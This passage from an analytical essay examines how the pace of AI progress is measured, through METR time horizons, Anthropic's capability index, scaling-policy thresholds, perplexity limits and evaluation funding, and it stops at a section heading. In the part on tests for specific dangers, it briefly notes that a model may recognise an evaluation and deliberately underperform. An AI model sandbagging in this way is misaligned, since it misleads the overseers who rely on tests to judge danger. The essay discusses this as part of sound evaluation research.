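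The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

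The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Each assumption stretches the scale differently, so adding more models wouldn't necessarily narrow the second range.

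The baseline is also uncertain because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later acceleration look larger. If that stretch put the earlier slope 20% below Anthropic's normal rate, measuring against the normal rate would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5.

METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't build that series themselves, and because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

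### A jump or a steeper line

A single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from public models alone. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line through eight of its models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend, whereas the later Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it.

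The unreleased models make a jump alone unlikely, but *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also fits the points on METR's chart quite well. In that fit, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the faster pace begins ten weeks after Mythos Preview.

The two readings lead to different forecasts because a one-time jump does not raise the pace in later years, as a steeper slope does. The earlier pace was 14 points a year. Two more years at 1.9 times that pace would add 53 points, compared with 46 points at 1.63 times. The difference is about half a year of progress at the earlier pace.

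*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. The slope of the industry's best ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, but the acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, with Anthropic about a year behind.

This explanation would also fit METR's finding that its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

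Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up. A trend for the whole frontier can similarly steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

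If Anthropic sped up because it adopted a training method late, its new pace might hold steady, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace could keep rising. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Some of the evidence that would help readers choose between the remaining explanations was redacted.

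### Expert judgement

There is little scored evidence on whether people forecast better with these series than without them, because forecasters rarely answer the same question on the same date. METR's assessment allows a rough comparison. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Both knew the published trends, and both erred in the same direction as the seven-month extrapolation.

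Employees' impressions are hard to use as a substitute for a measurement series. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their average personal speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is compatible with AI progress being only twice as fast. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so doubling its pace through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that labour would have to rise about 10 times.

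The same reasoning shows that the polls measure progress imprecisely, because a modest change in any of these assumptions turns a 12-fold personal speed-up into a very different overall pace. In May 2026 METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. A benchmark series has faults too, but outsiders can at least examine how its results depend on the method.

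The series also made forecasting errors visible quickly. Cotra could correct a forecast within weeks because a new measurement arrived on the same scale as the old ones. Without such measurements, a forecaster who predicts progress that is too slow may not find out until the predicted date.

### A threshold set by past progress

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold if overall capabilities are progressing, or about to progress, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is plausibly the reason.

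Testing a new model alone isn't enough to apply this rule, which needs present and past slopes on the same scale. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

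The estimates were very close to the threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The uncertainty in any of these estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

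A constant offset at a known date would not change either slope, but a stretch in the scale could change whether the company appears to have crossed the threshold. If the true ratio is 1.7 and newer benchmarks stretch the scale by 20%, the measured ratio is 2.04 and the company appears to have crossed it. Compressing the scale could hide a real crossing. A gap in the early record would make the baseline less certain.

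Using the "fastest" pace as the baseline also tends to set the threshold too high. With monthly readings like those in the worked example, a slope measured over one year has a standard error of about 17%. If the true pace was the same in four years, the fastest of the four would still look about 17% too fast on average, by chance. Twice that rate is 2.3 times the true one, so the company could more than double its pace before the rule applied. More frequent readings or a longer definition of "sustained" would shrink the measurement error, and choosing the baseline period in advance would avoid the bias from picking the fastest year.

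### Limits tied to perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should share a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next. Its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

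and its perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss.

OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured this on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

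Perplexity covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A forecast that extended the perplexity series through those years would have predicted almost no progress, while METR's time horizons grew quickly.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but found it less suitable as a limit. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, a difference of more than a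 year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. He measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, then predicted each reasoning model's ECI score from that perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best open-weight models. If this carried over to closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. But developers under a cap would probably put more effort into other methods, so the past relationship might not hold.

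Checking a model against a fixed loss limit doesn't require knowing the past trend, so a gap in the record does little harm. OpenAI could skip a year and still check whether its next model had crossed 0.76. A change in how loss is measured would do much more harm. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss of 0.84 instead of 0.76. That shift is more than a third of all the progress since GPT-3.5, and it would let a developer train a considerably stronger model under the same limit.

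Analysts can keep a change of tokenizer from distorting the loss by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made his figures independent of the tokenizer. Replacing the test code is harder to correct for. A new sample might be easier to predict, or some of it might leak into training, and either would lower the measured loss without making the model more capable. OpenAI could correct for this by testing its older models on the new sample for comparison.

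Outsiders can't make that correction because they have neither the code nor the base models. They also can't compare companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one doesn't mean the same as 0.76 at the other. A shared test text would solve that problem, but every developer would have to keep it out of training for years. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could check whether a falling loss came from a better model or an easier test.

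## The case for changing or one-off evaluations

An evaluator may have good reasons to end a series. The old test may measure the wrong thing, or fail to detect something that a new test would. If its results have become famous, they may attract investment that speeds up AI development. Each repeat also costs money that could pay for testing a new danger.

### A consistent record of the wrong quantity

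In his essay, Gregory Lewis looks for a good y-axis for AI capability and finds none. He compares benchmarks to school exams. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better. Performance on those ten questions is only loosely related to mathematical ability. That is enough to rank two people, but the relation has to be almost exact to show how far apart they are or whether one of them is improving faster than before.

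Time horizons have this problem too, even though an hour is a real unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis shows that if hours are treated as amounts of capability, this increase of 426 minutes is a greater advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, which is not unusual. Lewis also found that horizons closely follow the plain share of METR's tasks that a model solves, which rises by about six percentage points with each doubling. The same results can therefore look like steady or explosive progress, depending on the scale used.

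This matters for forecasts because of the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's suite combines a collection of very short tasks, about a quarter of the total, with collections of longer ones. A long task usually requires many small steps, so it separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. If a task has 20 steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 36% to 67%. Lewis suggests that steady progress would look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which happened around the time of the apparent speed-up. The benchmarks behind the ECI also separated models more sharply after 2024, by a factor of about 1.5, so the two measures might share the same distortion.

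WeirdML V2, a single test without such a join, showed no acceleration. That fits Lewis's explanation, but Epoch AI gives another. The test doesn't let models use external tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working without them.

The best reply to Lewis is that the suspected distortion comes from joining unlike tests, which is a reason to be careful about changing tests. There would be no more reason to think that a new test's scale was the true one. Lewis's argument also doesn't affect the record of when models first completed particular tasks. If a model first completed a certain task in March 2026, that is true on every scale. Only the extrapolation depends on the scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how difficulty for AI changes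 with task length, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. That would help forecasters see where the scale is stretched without abandoning it.

Lewis would rather break big questions into specific ones and answer them with concrete indicators, such as security incidents and insurance premiums for the risk of cyberattacks. Those are good indicators, but someone has to collect them for years before they show a trend. Lewis's own historical example also supports continuing to measure with imperfect instruments. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, and scientists arrived at a proper temperature scale by going back and forth between theory and imperfect readings. If they had stopped measuring until the theory was ready, they would have had little to test it against.

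### Extrapolated horizons and work inside companies

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to serve as a bellwether of AI progress. Naam made a similar objection in November 2026, comparing the horizons that forecasters use with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own employees' work. At 80% success, the forecasters' horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

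METR didn't measure either side of these ratios. It had no reliable readings for such strong models, so Naam used estimates that convert a model's ECI score into a METR horizon. He divided them by internal horizons based on Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model and on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November subtitled *The jagged frontier*. If he used the same internal figures throughout, his ratios imply the following lengths:

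| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon on internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| ECI-based estimate, same model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| ECI-based estimate, best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |

The ratios of 133 and 177 combine two gaps, because they compare one company's internal work with the best model from any company. The choice of model accounts for about a factor of four, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

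They also answer one objection that Naam discusses, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data. Another objection is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. It would have to be very poor to explain the whole gap, because in the conversion by Ho and colleagues, the horizon doubles with every four months or so of progress in capability. A factor of 33 would therefore require an error of about 20 months.

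Naam's critics also point to impossible tasks, which is a stronger objection. Employees may ask for things that no one could do with the information given, whereas evaluators try to remove such tasks from a benchmark. Suppose 10% of internal requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With $\beta = 1$ in METR's success curve, that halves the 80% horizon. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to a quarter, and if more than 20% are, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. The effect is larger with a flatter curve. At $\beta = 0.5$, 15% impossible requests would shorten the horizon 16-fold.

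Impossible tasks lower a 50% horizon much less than an 80% horizon, so comparing 50% horizons helps show how much of the gap they explain. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people between two and four hours, which suggests an internal 50% horizon of about two hours. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was roughly ten times its 80% horizon. If the same is true of OpenAI's model, its ECI-based horizon would be about 66 hours at 50% success, and the ratio would still be around 30. This rough calculation assumes that the 46% and the 12 minutes describe similar work, but it suggests that impossible requests are only part of the explanation.

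There is probably a large gap, then, between benchmark horizons and performance on ordinary work. Its effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays constant. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's November pace of 3.6 months each. If the gap stays constant, anyone who expected month-long benchmark tasks to mean month-long real projects would be about that much too early. This is a serious error, but it doesn't change the trend.

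Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. With a slower trend, each further doubling would push the forecast date back further. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time is robust, but that analysis used METR's own tasks, so it doesn't rebut Naam's claim.

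Four months is a short time for judging a trend. At METR's pace, the horizon would grow by 1.1 doublings in that time. If two readings are each typically off by half a doubling, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.7, so even a result of no growth would be only 1.6 standard errors from METR's trend. OpenAI may have enough internal data to measure the change more precisely, but its tasks also change. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI post from 6 September, describes agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If employees hand over harder two-hour tasks as the models improve, the success rate on two-hour tasks can stay flat while the models get better. Settling how fast the horizon is growing would take a longer record with a fixed sample of real work.

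That September post also describes the same company's agents much more favourably. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, because completing some well-specified tasks with supervision is easier than completing four out of five ordinary requests. A forecaster has to decide which standard is closer to the event being forecast. For an AI that replaces engineers, it is probably Naam's.

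### What new tests find

When METR updated its suite in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, time horizons on tasks that a program can check kept growing exponentially. If METR had only added longer tasks of the same kind to its old suite, its results would have shown this growth but not how poorly the models did on tasks that depend on judgement.

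The zero is stronger evidence if METR tried many designs, but Newsroom America doesn't give the number. With 20 designs, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 100, the limit would be 3%. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the zero, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff. The ratings do show why a yes-or-no test of usefulness may be too coarse to track progress, since models can improve a great deal before their first success.

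Testing different kinds of work separately reveals differences that an index such as the ECI averages away. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. If those tasks were similarly long and $\beta$ were 1, a model would need a horizon 11 times as long to raise its success rate from 25% to 79%. At METR's November pace, that increase would take about a year.

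New designs can also answer questions that time horizons and other tests of a model working alone can't, such as how much faster people work with a better model. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task, though, and optimising a script is the kind of work on which models have improved quickly.

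The first round of a new test shows how capable a model is, but not how fast models are improving. A score of 80% suggests slow progress if the model's predecessor would have scored 78% a year ago, and fast progress if it would have scored 30%. METR's most useful result for forecasting judgement was the move from below the bar to borderline above it, which METR needed ratings a year apart to find. Even with such ratings, Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check.

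Evaluators can create some of the missing history by giving the new tasks to older models, though this takes more expert grading. METR's pilot design is well suited to this. If later rounds keep the same task and a group using Opus 4.6, each new model's speed-up can be compared with the first. The speed-up will eventually level off, because a script can only get so fast.

New tests that rely on special access are harder to repeat, and outsiders can't easily check them. For its October assessment of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The evidence in a public series is less revealing, but anyone who disagrees with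 METR's reading of its horizon data can refit the curve.

### When a chart becomes a target

Developers can train their models to do well on a well-known series, which makes measured progress faster than real progress. The series can also attract money and talent, which speeds up real progress.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the first would be easy. It notes that METR's original data had only six tasks between two and four hours long, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. Most were cybersecurity contests, which test a skill with dangerous uses that developers were wary of encouraging at the time. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests. Lewis's figure of six percentage points per doubling also supports this, since it means that doubling a model's horizon on the later suite of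 228 tasks takes about 14 more successes.

Changing the tasks regularly makes this kind of training less rewarding. So does keeping them secret, which METR does with most of its suite. Building a second suite to the same specification and keeping it private would be a fair test of whether developers have targeted the chart. If horizons rise faster on METR's tasks than on the new ones, some of the measured progress is probably specific to METR's suite.

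The argument about money comes from *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), whose author built one of the tasks in METR's suite and is now less proud of having worked on general capability evaluations. The essay examines whose decisions the time-horizon chart has informed. Its main example is a January 2026 article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who called agents' performance on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. Using METR's doubling time of about seven months, they expected agents to do a full day's expert work reliably by 2028 and a century's by 2037. The essay also cites an *Atlantic* article that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble and a *New York Times* article that described both optimists and worriers using it.

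The author therefore concludes that the chart is now more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public. Ordinary users already have a fair idea of what AI can do because many of them use it every day. Companies and investors gain from faster automation, while everyone else bears the risks. If the chart helps those who want to speed up automation, it may do more harm than good, even though the people behind it want the opposite.

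The comparison with Moore's law explains how a trend line could speed up progress. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company and had predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, called the law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in 2000, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it, and invested accordingly. Carver Mead, who coined the term "Moore's law", had said in 1992 that the curve looked like a physical law only in retrospect, and that for the people living through it, it was about what they allowed themselves to believe. On this view, METR's chart could speed up AI just by convincing companies that their competitors will keep to the curve, even if it isn't a training target.

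The essay shows that investors have read and cited the chart, but not that they invested more because of it, and Sequoia had other reasons to invest in AI. There is also some evidence against a close parallel with Moore's law. Chip makers aimed for a published rate and roughly kept to it. METR published a doubling time of seven months in March 2025, but horizons have since doubled about every four months. Moore spoke of moving at least as fast as the curve, so a faster pace doesn't refute the comparison, but the published doubling time evidently didn't determine the pace.

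Better evidence could come from developers' internal plans and budgets or from investment data. Plans or budgets would be the most direct evidence if they showed a developer moving staff or computing power to meet a horizon target. The author thinks that some developers aim for higher horizons, but offers no documents. METR notes on its results page that a horizon may appear some time after the model's release, so news of the horizon is separate from news of the model. If funding or share prices regularly moved after an unexpectedly high or low horizon, that would show the chart has an effect of its own.

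METR published no new horizon for 196 days in 2026, and its later measurements show no sign that progress slowed during that gap. This is weak evidence about whether publishing horizons speeds up progress, because developers plan large training runs many months ahead and investors had plenty of other news about AI.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, offers a good counter-argument, that the METR chart seems to inform governments effectively. It describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad survey of the science on AI capabilities and risks. The chart also helped persuade some prominent people to support slowing AI down. Companies can judge competitors' models by using them, and investors can look at revenue. Governments have fewer substitutes for the chart, so they would probably lose more if it disappeared.

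The essay doesn't propose giving up evaluation. It praises METR's work on monitorability, which measures how easily people can tell what an AI system is doing, because such a test implies a view of how AI should develop. If developers compete to raise their scores, their models become easier to supervise. The essay's reasoning therefore supports a long-running series on monitorability, and it would be an advantage if developers treated the measure as a target.

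### Tests for a specific danger

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model that might be able to carry out a particular cyberattack. The attack would take a skilled person 12 hours, which is also the model's 50% horizon, so the trend gives an even chance of success, which is nearly useless for the decision. Models tend to succeed every time on some tasks of a given length and fail every time on others. The obvious way to learn which kind of task the attack is would be to let the model try it in a sealed test environment.

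One properly checked success in a direct test shows that a model can do the task, but failures are less conclusive. After ten failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures. Ruling out such low rates may be necessary because an attacker can keep trying. The testers may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

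Google's report is organised by type of danger and assesses cybersecurity separately from weapons risks. It compares Gemini 4 Argon with critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause serious harm without further safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide about a release. A general trend would be of little use in judging whether the model can help someone make a weapon, because a model can be good at software and poor at laboratory biology. An evaluator who spends the month's budget on another time-horizon measurement learns nothing about a newly discovered danger.

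The difficulty is that a reassuring result expires. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a harmful task, its odds are 1 to 9. With $\beta = 1$, its horizon has to grow ninefold for the odds to become even. That takes 3.2 doublings, or about 11 months at METR's November pace. If the doubling time were seven months, it would take 22. The one-off test gives the starting point, but the developer can't work out how long the result will hold without an estimate of pace. (The calculation also assumes that success on this task rises as it does on average, whereas a real model may go from never succeeding to always succeeding between two versions.)

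A one-off test is better than a trend when the decision is about a model that already exists, the harmful task is specific, and the response can be immediate, such as delaying a release or restricting access. A trend is better when the response takes a long time. If hospitals need a year to secure their systems against a new kind of attack, a test that first comes back positive on the day of release is too late for them.

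One-off tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, while a general series can give warning before anyone has identified a specific danger. If horizons suddenly started growing twice as fast, evaluators would have reason to repeat their specific tests earlier than planned, including those the previous model had failed by a wide margin. This is perhaps the best reason for an organisation concerned only with catastrophic risks to keep funding a measure of ordinary software work.

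### Opposing continuity or a single series

If evaluators could run three permanent series instead of one, METR would continue its checkable tasks, companies would measure their agents on a fixed sample of real work, and experts would grade a set of judgement tasks every year. This would answer Naam's objection, and the weakness METR found with its judgement tasks would show up as a separate trend. Both objections are to relying on a single series of checkable tasks. Lewis's objection would remain, because combining three imperfect scales doesn't produce a true one, but it applies just as much to a one-off test used to say how much better one model is than another.

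The investment argument is closer to an argument against continuity itself. Sequoia's investors could extrapolate METR's results to 2037 only because METR had kept measuring, and three public charts might give them more to extrapolate. But the argument is about general capabilities, so it doesn't rule out repeated measures of safety. It would also apply to a striking one-off demonstration.

Cost is the only argument against continuity that applies in every field, because on a fixed budget each repeated measurement takes money from some other test. The strength of this argument depends on what a repeat costs and what evaluators could learn by spending the money elsewhere. It is weak when an evaluator can cheaply rerun the series on stored models, and strong when scores have reached the test's ceiling while a newly discovered danger goes untested.

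## Paying for measurement when budgets vary

Running an existing test on another model is fairly cheap, but building the next test is expensive, at least for time horizons, because somebody has to pay people to attempt the new tasks. Those tasks have to get longer as fast as the models improve, which raises the cost.

### What a reading costs

METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's horizon. In theory the runs take a day, but software breaks and tasks need repairs. In the year to 8 May 2026, METR added at least 18 models to its results. Evaluating 18 models one after another would take 18 to 36 weeks, which helps explain why METR skips some releases.

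Developers give METR many of its tokens for free. An evaluator without free tokens has to raise money to buy them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $600,000 in July 2026 for computing alone.

Timing people takes much more labour. Kwa and colleagues used 286 timings from about 460 attempts at one collection of tasks. In the other attempts, people failed, broke the rules or worked on tasks that the study left out. METR recorded everyone's screen and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. In separate research on programmers' productivity, METR paid $150 an hour and later $50. At those rates, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the time-horizon study would cost between $126,000 and $379,000, before bonuses and staff time.

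If an evaluator wants three timings per task, and the same share of attempts is usable, the cost grows with task length as follows:

| Task length | Paid hours per task | Cost per task | Cost of 31 such tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 39 | $1,900 to $5,800 | $60,000 to $180,000 |
| 40 hours (a week) | 193 | $9,700 to $29,000 | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 806 | $40,000 to $121,000 | $1.2 million to $3.7 million |

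The suite METR released in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the cost of timing tasks at the frontier rises tenfold a year. The table probably understates the cost of the longest tasks, since more people will give up on a month-long task than on a day-long one.

### How evaluators save money

Asking an expert how long a task would take is cheaper than paying someone to do it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in METR's November suite are estimates. This is reasonable, because METR's error figures for timed attempts and estimates imply that one timed attempt is only about as informative as 1.6 estimates, which is poor value when the attempt takes 40 hours of paid work.

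That comparison assumes that the estimates err independently. If experts tend to overestimate long tasks, collecting more estimates won't reveal the error, and the scale will overstate their length. Timing eight week-long tasks once each would take about 515 paid hours and measure such a shared error only to within a factor of 1.6, so a 50% error in the newly added task lengths would probably go unnoticed.

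Cost also affects which tasks evaluators choose. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human timings more expensive. If one slip ruins a ten-hour attempt, the evaluator has to pay for more attempts to get a usable time. Real work is often less forgiving, so using few tasks that punish mistakes may make models look more capable than they would be in a job.

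Cutting pay can damage a comparison too. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025, and it began a second experiment that August to see how the effect was changing. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable. The main reason was that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task had taken. Keeping the old rate would have removed one of these problems, but not the main one.

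### Who pays for the main AI series

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of a $38 million award went to METR, and the rest supported work at RAND. The announcement gives no end date. METR's other donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

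Epoch AI depends much more on one source. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has provided about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. The funder's larger general grants came in June 2022 and then every April from 2023 to 2025. The next, of $22.7 million, came 18 months later, in October 2026. Epoch AI doesn't list how long each grant is meant to last. If the 2025 grant was meant for a year, as the earlier ones seem to have been, Epoch AI had to cover another six months with other money. It received $2.74 million in March 2026, but that was for tracking data centers.

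Epoch AI also earns money from contracts with clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms. The list omits the value of these contracts, so the 96% refers only to donations.

Governments pay for evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These programmes don't need to find donors, but ministers or legislators can change their priorities at the next budget. A cut to the British institute could also affect METR, which receives donations from it.

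### What stopped, and why

The largest public series to end in this period was probably the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, used it to test models that anyone could download. Fourrier, who leads evaluation there, counts 11,000 models tested over two years, or about 15 a day.

Hugging Face had already broken the leaderboard's continuity once, in 2024, when it replaced all the benchmarks. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the old ones had become too easy for models. In February 2025 the company re-evaluated 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct mathematical answers in an unexpected format. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the correction raised the average score on the math benchmark by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models by more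 than 200 places in the overall ranking.

The leaderboard closed a month later. In a post on the company's site on 14 March, burtenshaw announced the retirement and recommended several leaderboards run by others, saying it was more sustainable to share the work than to rely on one company. That suggests the workload mattered, but burtenshaw gave no explicit reason. One dismayed reader suggested that large models could have moved to a paid leaderboard because they cost so much to test. Sharing the work spreads the cost, but each replacement measures something different, so together they don't continue the old series.

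The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also closed its leaderboards to new submissions at the end of April 2025. The notice on Ai2's *Leaderboards* said past results would remain visible but gave no reason for the closure.

A shortage of money seems less likely to explain METR's 196 days without a new horizon. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR described its suite as nearly saturated and itself as "investing heavily in hiring". In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, it thanked donors for generous support that helped it recruit more researchers. Most of that report is about a risk assessment of four AI companies, for which METR examined their most capable internal models. METR wants to repeat such assessments periodically, so while its horizon series was at its ceiling, it put much of its effort into work that could become another series.

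None of these is a clear case of an AI series ending for lack of money. Some smaller projects may have ended that way, since they can stop without any announcement. But to prevent the interruptions of 2025 and 2026, a funder would have had to pay for harder tasks earlier, because keeping the old tests running would have done little.

### Three ways to spend the same money

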